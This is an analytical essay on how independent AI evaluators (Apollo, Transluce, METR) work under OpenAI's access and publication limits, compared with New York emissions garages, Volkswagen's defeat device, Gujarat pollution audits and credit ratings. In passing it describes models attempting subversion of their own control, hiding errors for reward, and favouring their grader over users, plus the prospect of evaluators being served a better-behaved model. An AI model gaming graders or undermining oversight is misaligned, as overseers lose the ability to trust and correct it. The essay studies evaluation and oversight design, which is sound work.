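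Goodfire also has a connection to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic still holds the stake. If it does, Goodfire is studying the models of its investor's competitor, which might make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI or make OpenAI more careful about what it shares. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi.

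METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the training run and access OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. According to Mother Jones, it had written in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

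### Transluce's limits on publication

From early December, Transluce has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released outside the company, and read their reasoning traces. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI can refuse any request, including one that might lead to an embarrassing discovery. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

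Transluce has editorial control over its report, although OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. These terms are an improvement on the sample clauses OpenAI published a year earlier, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing.

However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose OpenAI's tests reliably catch deception in a released model but miss it in a newer, internal one. Transluce could publish the good result but not the bad one. Its report, though accurate, might then reassure readers about tests that had failed on the more important model.

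The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to this committee, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. People responsible for OpenAI will therefore see findings that the public doesn't, but the arrangement gives outsiders no way to check how the board responds.

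### How Apollo's agreement works

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Apollo is looking for subversion, by which it means attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
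- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Safeguards could detect the reasoning behind it.

For this work, OpenAI agreed to provide relevant code and data, reinforcement learning records, including rewards and available reasoning traces, and the ability to question intermediate versions of a model. Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it could be unfavourable.

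A similar rule applies when Apollo publishes. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is hard to enforce because much of the unfavourable evidence will also be confidential. For example, a record showing that OpenAI had accidentally rewarded a model for hiding errors would probably also reveal how OpenAI designs its rewards. If OpenAI asked Apollo to remove the record for that reason, Apollo would have trouble proving that the real reason was embarrassment. Apollo also has the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This right is more useful because Apollo can use it without proving anything about OpenAI's motives.

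OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to about confidential matters, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo must keep a record of formal conversations and do its work on OpenAI's equipment. If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees tell it unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation (a formal statement). For example, if an approved employee said that OpenAI skipped a safety check during part of a training run, Apollo could not publish that based on the employee's word alone.

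1. Apollo may not publish this just because the employee said it.
2. Apollo can look for the gap in the records it has access to. If the records establish that OpenAI skipped the check, Apollo can report the finding, subject to the rules on redaction.
3. If the records are missing or unclear, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo can publish the information.
4. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say that it declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. It still can't publish what the employee told it.

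There is a good case for requiring confirmation. An employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and a published mistake would harm both OpenAI and Apollo. The right to report a refusal also discourages OpenAI from refusing without a good reason.

But readers who learn only that OpenAI declined to attest to a claim about its training can't tell whether the claim is false, nobody at the company can verify it, or it is true and damaging. Asking for an attestation may also reveal who spoke to Apollo, especially if only two or three people knew about the skipped check. After the October dismissals, an employee might reasonably decide not to talk to Apollo, which would then have nothing to ask OpenAI to confirm.

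### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

As soon as OpenAI announced the agreements, critics said they fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, that the evaluators had very narrow scopes. She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

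OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's head of frontier assurance work, said the evaluators would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

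OpenAI is right that the access is deeper than most evaluators get, since outside testers don't ordinarily see training data or query intermediate versions of a model. It also has legitimate reasons to restrict access to Slack, which probably contains personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to safety. But an employee-like arrangement would at least let evaluators talk to colleagues without asking the company first. Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce's statement is stronger evidence than the critics' complaints because it had just signed an agreement with OpenAI and had reason to describe it favourably.

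The agreements also leave out much of what Anthropic had said embedded evaluators could do. As thezvi argues, none of the four evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could find that a model behaved well throughout training and still not know whether managers had ignored a warning about releasing it.

It is less clear that OpenAI has abandoned the promise. The agreements are pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a longer assessment in early 2027 that would cover more models and include information about how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the voluntary White House accord and, according to thezvi, did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may be quietly retreating from the pledge, or it may just be describing a first step cautiously. It has so far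 provided less than employee-like access, and nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it plans to provide the rest.

Anthropic has received less of this criticism, but its promise is no easier to verify. When it announced the partnership with Accenture, it said many details were still being worked out. Critics can quote the limits on Apollo and Transluce because both evaluators published them.

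### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (Infobae, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during talks. He also said that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

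These statements conflict less than they seem to. The largest reinforcement learning run is one part of one model's training, so Chen could be right about how much material it contains and Meinke right about how little of the company's work it covers. Chen's word "initial" may also matter, because OpenAI had described the assessment as having two stages, and Apollo planned a first report on training and a second on the other three claims. If OpenAI meant only the first stage, a narrow start might be compatible with the agreement. OpenAI did not specify which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate, and neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

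A large reinforcement learning run is a good place to start looking for an incentive towards subversion. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI found that as this stage of training continues, models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users ask for. But a training run can't support all four claims. One of them is that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear attempt would disprove this, but to support it, Apollo would need records from enough of OpenAI's internal use to make a missed attempt unlikely, and a training run doesn't contain those records.

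Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo about the pilot that Apollo's access was insufficient for what it had to assess. Nightingale expected that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also describes this as a possible outcome. Apollo had already declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for lack of evidence, so it might well do so again.

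Apollo did not withdraw. It had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, and Meinke complained during the pilot, while OpenAI could still widen the access. Chen's reaction suggests that the complaint may have strained the relationship, and Apollo still needs OpenAI's agreement to see anything more. As of 5 December, the two were still negotiating, and Apollo's final report had no publication date.

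## Vehicle emissions tests and Volkswagen

Too few outside evaluations of AI models have been done to measure whether evaluators that depend on a developer become lenient. Researchers can measure this in vehicle emissions testing, because garages inspect millions of cars under the same rules and some have more reason than others to fear losing a customer. Volkswagen's diesel cars are also one of the best-known cases of a gamed test, and outsiders exposed the problem without the company's money or permission.

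### Garages that inspect their own customers' cars

In New York State, licensed private garages carry out emissions tests. This is a client-pays model, since the motorist chooses the garage and pays for the test. The people who breathe the exhaust have no part in the transaction.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied these tests from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage earned little from each test and could not attract customers by charging less. Garages could earn far more from repairs, typically making a gross margin of 50% on work such as servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, which cost an estimated $2,200 a year. A garage that failed a car might win one repair job, but the owner could take the car to a competitor for a second test.

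A dishonest garage can pass a polluting car by erasing emissions fault codes from the car's onboard computer just before the test. Erasing them also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has had enough driving time to check the emissions system. A car fails if too many indicators are unset. The rules allow two unset indicators for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, so this trick is easier with older cars.

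### Measuring leniency

Nobody recorded which passes were fraudulent, so Bennett and colleagues inferred each garage's leniency from its pass rate. They used 28 million tests from 11,423 garages and adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area and year of the test. A single old car may pass because its owner looks after it, but a garage that passes more cars than expected across all its tests is probably more lenient. They measured competition by counting the other garages within 0.2 miles of each one, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6.

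Each additional nearby competitor raised a garage's pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. About 93% of cars passed, so out of 100,000 cars roughly 7,000 would fail, and one more nearby garage would turn about 89 of those failures into passes. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six competitors. Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests if no garage had had a nearby competitor.

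This is a small effect. Earlier studies of tailpipe tests, an older method, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently, so competition within two blocks probably explains only a little of the leniency. But two blocks is a narrow definition of competition, because a garage that counts as having no competitors may have a rival half a mile away, and motorists can easily drive there.

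Mechanics learning tricks from their neighbours could also explain why pass rates are higher where garages cluster. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that inspect only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by a police department or an electricity company. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates were no higher where more garages were nearby.

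Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for cars from before 2001, whose tests are easier to cheat on, but made almost no difference for newer cars. Competition also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, most of which close within two years, responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones.

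Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. Drivers in busy areas might, for instance, maintain their cars better. But better maintenance probably wouldn't raise the pass rate only for the cars that are easiest to cheat for.

### What motorists did after a failed test

Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose the customers they failed. Some owners may have had other reasons for not returning, such as selling the car, but that would not explain the link with competition.

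This is direct evidence of client exit, in which the assessed party leaves after an unfavourable finding. Outsiders can rarely observe client exit in AI. The garages also show that clients can influence an assessor without threatening it, since an owner only has to notice that customers don't come back after a failed test.

The pressure to keep clients seems to affect garages more than individual inspectors. Most inspectors earn hourly wages, undercover investigations have found few bribes, and inspectors who change jobs tend to adopt the pass rate of their new garage. If AI evaluators work the same way, rules about individual employees' financial interests, such as Apollo's, would not remove this pressure on the evaluator.

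### Why more competition can lower standards

Competition usually encourages businesses to give customers what they want. In emissions testing, customers want a pass, so competition encourages testers to give them one, even though the pollution harms other people.

Research on companies in general has found the opposite, that competition deters misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes one such study, in which companies that misbehaved later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only if they faced competitive pressure. The two findings are compatible because customers who feel cheated can punish a company by going to a competitor, but motorists have no reason to punish a garage that cheats on their behalf.

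More AI evaluators would therefore not necessarily mean stricter evaluations. A developer that dislikes a strict evaluator of biological risks can more easily find a lenient one if it has nine other organisations to choose from than if it has one.

However, this depends on how many favourable results the developer needs. A New York motorist needs only one pass. If the state chose three garages and required a pass from each, finding one lenient garage would not be enough. Similarly, a developer that hired several evaluators and let them all publish would gain much less from including a lenient one. Another remedy is to stop clients from choosing or paying their evaluators, which researchers have tested with pollution auditors in India.

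AI evaluators also differ from garages in ways that make the size of the effect hard to predict. They publish reports that other experts can criticise, so they have a public reputation to protect. But they have far fewer potential clients, so losing a client like OpenAI would hurt an evaluator much more than losing one motorist hurts a garage.

New York also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its garages in 2010. These audits, together with consumer complaints, led the state to revoke 66 garage licences and suspend 109. Bennett and colleagues still found signs of leniency during this period. No authority makes similar checks on AI evaluators.

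### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Volkswagen gamed the official emissions tests that a car model must pass before going on sale in the United States. In these tests, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main American schedule lasts about 31 minutes, covers less than 18 kilometres and peaks at about 91 km/h.

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car being tested on rollers can reach driving speeds without anyone turning the steering wheel, which rarely happens on a real road.

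EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and contribute to smog. Such software is a "defeat device" under American law, which prohibits it.

People had designed the software to detect tests, so this was the equivalent of gaming by an AI developer rather than by a model that had learned to recognise tests by itself.

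### Taking the cars onto the road

The researchers who exposed the problem had not set out to investigate Volkswagen. European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on certain road routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how diesels performed on American roads, so it hired a team from West Virginia University. Team members Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) say in slides about the project that they proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

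*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars. The team got two from rental agencies and the third from a private owner. They fitted each car with portable measuring equipment and drove it on five routes in California, including a motorway, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State.

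Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, also went through the official test at a laboratory run by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Official laboratory test | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
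| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) |

The first Volkswagen therefore emitted roughly 30 to 65 times as much on the road as it had in the laboratory. The team could rule out some innocent explanations because it had checked the cars' computers for faults and found none, and had compared its portable equipment with the laboratory's instruments.

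But these results did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Driving uphill or in heavy traffic can raise emissions, and each Volkswagen carried more than 300 kilograms of people and equipment. The BMW also exceeded the limit on the mountain road. The second Volkswagen sometimes stayed below the limit when cruising on flat motorways, so its emissions controls could work outside the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues suggested a technical reason for some of the first car's emissions, which rose further while it burned soot out of its exhaust filter.

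The researchers did not accuse any manufacturer of wrongdoing. They called the cars A, B and C instead of naming the manufacturers, and warned that results from three cars might not apply to others. They also could not point to a failed official test, because American rules did not require road tests for cars like these.

### From the report to the admission

The report is dated 15 May 2014, but according to Automotive Fleet, Volkswagen had learned of the results in March. In October, ICCT (2014) published a larger study of 15 diesel cars that combined the American measurements with European data.

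The EPA and CARB began their own investigations. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the university's work had "raised questions about emissions levels", and after the two agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices. On 18 September, the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law over about 499,000 cars in the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

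Sixteen months after the report, Volkswagen admitted using the software. It had been selling cars with the software in the United States since the 2009 model year.

The researchers could show that the cars behaved differently in the laboratory and on the road, but somebody had to examine the software or get an explanation from the company to establish why. The regulators were in a much stronger position to demand an explanation, because Volkswagen could not legally sell a car without an EPA certificate, and a car with a defeat device can't get one.

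Regulators did not get the truth immediately. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* says that Volkswagen lied and obstructed justice to keep the scheme going. The company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The guilty plea established that the cheating was intentional, which the road tests had left open.

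The plea agreement, published by the Justice Department, also required Volkswagen to give prosecutors documents, make its employees available for interviews, and retain an independent monitor. Volkswagen could propose three candidates for monitor, but prosecutors could reject any of them and ask for others. AI developers, by contrast, usually choose their own evaluators without needing anyone's approval.

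### Why the testers could publish

The researchers could publish because they needed nothing that only Volkswagen could provide. ICCT paid for the work, a rental agency or private owner supplied each car, and CARB provided the laboratory. Volkswagen could not end the testing early or remove a result from the report, and the researchers did not need it to invite them back.

The researchers may still have been biased, since a research group can have its own reasons to prefer a striking result. But anyone with similar equipment could have rented the same car models and repeated the tests. Readers therefore had to trust the researchers' judgement less than they have to trust METR's when a developer has redacted the evidence.

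Outsiders can examine released AI models in a similar way. LMArena could rank the public version of Llama 4 Maverick without Meta's help, and Epoch AI could run its own test of the public version of o3. A developer that gives evaluators a specially prepared model before release therefore risks exposure later if outsiders can repeat the test on the public version.

The comparison works best for models that anyone can download, because evaluators can run these on their own computers and the developer can't alter their copy. Most leading models, however, run on the developer's computers, and evaluators pay to send them questions. The developer could change the model during the tests or close an evaluator's account. It could also, in principle, recognise the account and give it a better-behaved version, which Volkswagen could not do with a rented car.

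The public version of a model also can't replace the helpful-only version that some evaluators need, and it may come without reasoning traces.

Evaluators can't use this method on unreleased models, and a developer may use some of its most capable models only inside the company. Testing after release can also come too late. Volkswagen's cars had been polluting for years before anyone exposed the software, and developers now replace their models within months. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall every copy the way a manufacturer can recall cars for repair.

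AI also has no regulator with powers like those the EPA used against Volkswagen. When Epoch AI measured a much lower score for o3 than OpenAI had reported, it could publish the difference but not compel OpenAI to explain it.

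## Pollution audits in Gujarat and credit ratings

New York's garages seem to go easier on motorists who can take their cars elsewhere, but nobody tested whether the garages would become stricter if motorists no longer chose and paid them. Researchers ran that kind of test on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For two years, they stopped a random half of the plants in an audit scheme from choosing or paying their auditors. Audit reports on those plants became much more accurate, and the dirtiest of the plants polluted less.

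The evidence from credit ratings is weaker because nobody ran an experiment. But Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the largest rating agencies, switched in 1974 from charging investors to charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and later gained a competitor that investors paid.

### Auditors hired by the plants they measured

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Under this client-pays model, the plant hired and paid the auditor.

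The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and could close a plant that submitted no report.

But auditors, plants and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The regulator barely used them, and industry sued unsuccessfully to have the scheme abolished, arguing that nobody followed up on the results. Low prices also suggested that auditors were skipping some of the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees.

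### What the researchers changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. Choosing at random prevented cleaner or more honest plants from volunteering for the new rules and making them look effective.

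The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool of money raised for the study. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about 10 days later.
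4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from each audit reading and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the repeat readings for that pollutant varied. For example, if an auditor reported 140 units, the college's repeat reading was 220, and the standard deviation was 100, the auditor had under-reported by 0.8 standard deviations. The researchers averaged these scores across pollutants.

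Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. The researchers did not warn those auditors or use the results to set their pay. These measurements let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the colleges' independent findings under both sets of rules.

### What happened to the reports

Under the old system, suspiciously many readings fell just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

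The colleges' readings showed no such cluster below the limit. They would have if plants had been spending just enough on pollution control to stay legal. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up figures, choosing ones that showed compliance without standing out.

Under the new rules, auditors reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings. False reporting fell substantially but didn't stop. The results for all pollutants together were similar. The ranges in this table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

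| Measure | Under the old rules | Change under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings just below the limit, compared with the colleges' readings | 27 percentage points | Down 18.5 points (12 to 25) |
| Extra readings anywhere within the limit, compared with the colleges' readings | 29 percentage points | Down 23 points (16 to 31) |
| Average under-reporting | 0.30 standard deviations | Down 0.21 (0.07 to 0.35) |

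The second row means that auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. One common measure of water pollution shows the scale of the third row. Its standard deviation was about 200 milligrams per litre among plants that discharged their wastewater directly, without further treatment, so under-reporting of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

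The new rules changed how the same audit firms reported, so they did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. Fifteen firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The researchers also compared these firms' readings with the colleges'. Under-reporting was 0.15 standard deviations lower under the new rules, but that difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.12).

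About 30% of plants submitted no report in a given year, so the researchers could measure honesty only among the rest. The main results held after they adjusted for differences between plants that did and didn't submit.

### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated effect on air pollution was small, and the true effect could easily be zero.

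This result is less secure than the results on reporting because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11. They had reason to believe the extreme readings, because those plants had broken the limits before and their other pollutants were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from -2.6 to 8. Average pollution could fall without more plants complying because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. For example, a plant that goes from 12 times the limit to 7 times is still breaking the law.

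The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains why the worst polluters responded. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants just over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if auditors reported their pollution honestly.

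Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, but they called these figures far from definitive. They also cautioned that two years may be too short to see how people adapt, since the staff who repeated the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

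Every plant under the new rules got all of the changes together. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not have tested each change on a separate group of plants and still obtained useful estimates. They also expected some of the changes to fail without the others.

| If the reform had included only | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | The fee might not cover the measurements, so auditors would still skip them |
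| Central payment | Plants could still choose the auditor known for the kindest reports |
| Repeat checks | Auditors would still gain clients from a reputation for leniency |
| Higher pay | Auditors could keep the extra money, or pass some back to the plant, and report as before |

Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but when the bonus began, it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants (standard error 0.09), which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers introduced the bonus for everyone at once, so they could not compare auditors who had it with similar auditors who didn't. They had also just shown each auditor how the formula scored their first-year readings, and learning how inaccurate they had looked might have made auditors more careful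 even without a bonus.

The repeat checks may also have had a separate effect. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules if one of their readings had recently been checked, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too. Duflo and colleagues consider this evidence tentative.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the reforms work in combination, but only weak evidence for any one of them alone. For example, paying AI evaluators from a common fund would copy only the central payment, unless developers also lost the power to choose their evaluators and someone checked the results.

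### When S&P started charging issuers

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Companies that issue bonds want high ratings, because investors will then lend to them at lower interest. An agency can charge the investors who use its ratings (investor-pays) or the companies it rates (issuer-pays).

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to study how charging issuers affected S&P's ratings. They looked at corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and rated by both agencies. Moody's charged issuers throughout those years, so its rating of the same bond provided a benchmark. If companies had become safer after 1974, both agencies should have raised their ratings.

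S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch but no longer differed from them afterwards. S&P's average rating rose by about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year per bond in 1974.

The increase in S&P's ratings was limited to bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees and bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more reason to want a better rating. If S&P had adopted a more generous scale for everyone, its other ratings should have risen too.

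But S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned good news about the companies. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that companies under contract with an agency share more non-public information with it. Bonsall found that after the agencies switched to issuer-pay, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones.

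A company that pays an agency may both share more information with it and get the benefit of the doubt. The selective increase fits the conflict of interest well, but it doesn't rule out Bonsall's explanation, because companies with lower ratings may also have had the most useful private information to offer. The evidence also comes from one agency's switch in the 1970s, and fees, regulation and the bond market have changed a great deal since then.

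### When investors paid a competitor

Egan-Jones charges investors, so it can rate a company that hasn't hired it. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, asked whether S&P's ratings improved once Egan-Jones began covering the same companies. According to a CFA Institute digest (2014), the data covered 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, with about 12,000 observations. S&P rated all the companies before Egan-Jones did.

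Xia compared S&P's ratings with a separate estimate of each company's chance of default, based on how far its assets could fall before it couldn't pay its debts. Suppose a company has $100 million in assets and $70 million in debts, and its assets typically gain or lose $15 million in a year. Its assets could fall by twice that amount before they no longer covered its debts. The assets of a similar company with $85 million in debts could fall by only $15 million, so an agency with informative ratings should rate it lower.

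S&P's ratings had only a weak relationship with this estimate before Egan-Jones covered a company, and were three times more responsive to it afterwards. Share or bond prices can also show whether a rating contains new information. Xia found that investors reacted more strongly in the three days around an S&P downgrade once Egan-Jones was covering the company. The result for upgrades was not statistically significant.

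Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, which makes the cause harder to establish. If it tended to start covering companies when investors were becoming more interested in their finances, S&P might have looked more closely then anyway. But S&P responded only when Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. Greater interest in a company would not obviously explain that pattern, whereas an agency's worry about being caught with an inflated rating would.

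Earlier research found the opposite effect with Fitch, another agency paid by issuers. After Fitch entered the market, S&P and Moody's gave companies more favourable and less informative ratings. Fitch was competing for the same customers, like a new garage in New York. Egan-Jones competed for investors' approval instead, so issuers could not reward S&P for copying it.

An investor-paid agency can improve other agencies' ratings without producing better ratings itself. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model consistently led to stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and either similarly or less accurate.

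Investors who pay for ratings can also have conflicts of interest. The SEC raised this concern in January 2013, when it sanctioned Egan-Jones for material misstatements in its application for official registration, according to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). Some investors have to hold more capital against low-rated bonds but still want the higher interest that risky bonds pay, so they would benefit from generous ratings on those bonds. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, as those investors would want. Businesses that pay for AI evaluations could have a similar conflict if they have already built a product on the model and would lose money from a bad result.

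### Whether reputation keeps raters honest

The usual defence of issuer-pays is that a rating agency's income depends on its credibility. If investors stop believing its ratings, companies will have no reason to pay for them, so inflating one client's rating risks the income from all the others. The same argument applies to an AI evaluator whose name a developer wants in its system card.

Some evidence supports this. S&P's reaction to Egan-Jones is easiest to explain if S&P cared about looking wrong. S&P was also more accurate than an investor-paid competitor, which shows that an agency paid by its clients can still do good work. Duflo and colleagues also report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices, even under Gujarat's old system.

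However, reputation doesn't seem to protect every rating equally. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with an agency got better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they gave the agency or to pressure it. Investors seemed to notice, because they paid less for those companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. This could partly protect them, but the ratings had still become less useful to them.

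Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied ratings of complex packages of debt and found that a rating agency's internal surveillance team made more accurate judgements than its more business-oriented ratings team. Both teams had the same employer and the same public reputation to protect, which suggests that an agency as a whole can care about its reputation while the people closest to its clients still favour those clients.

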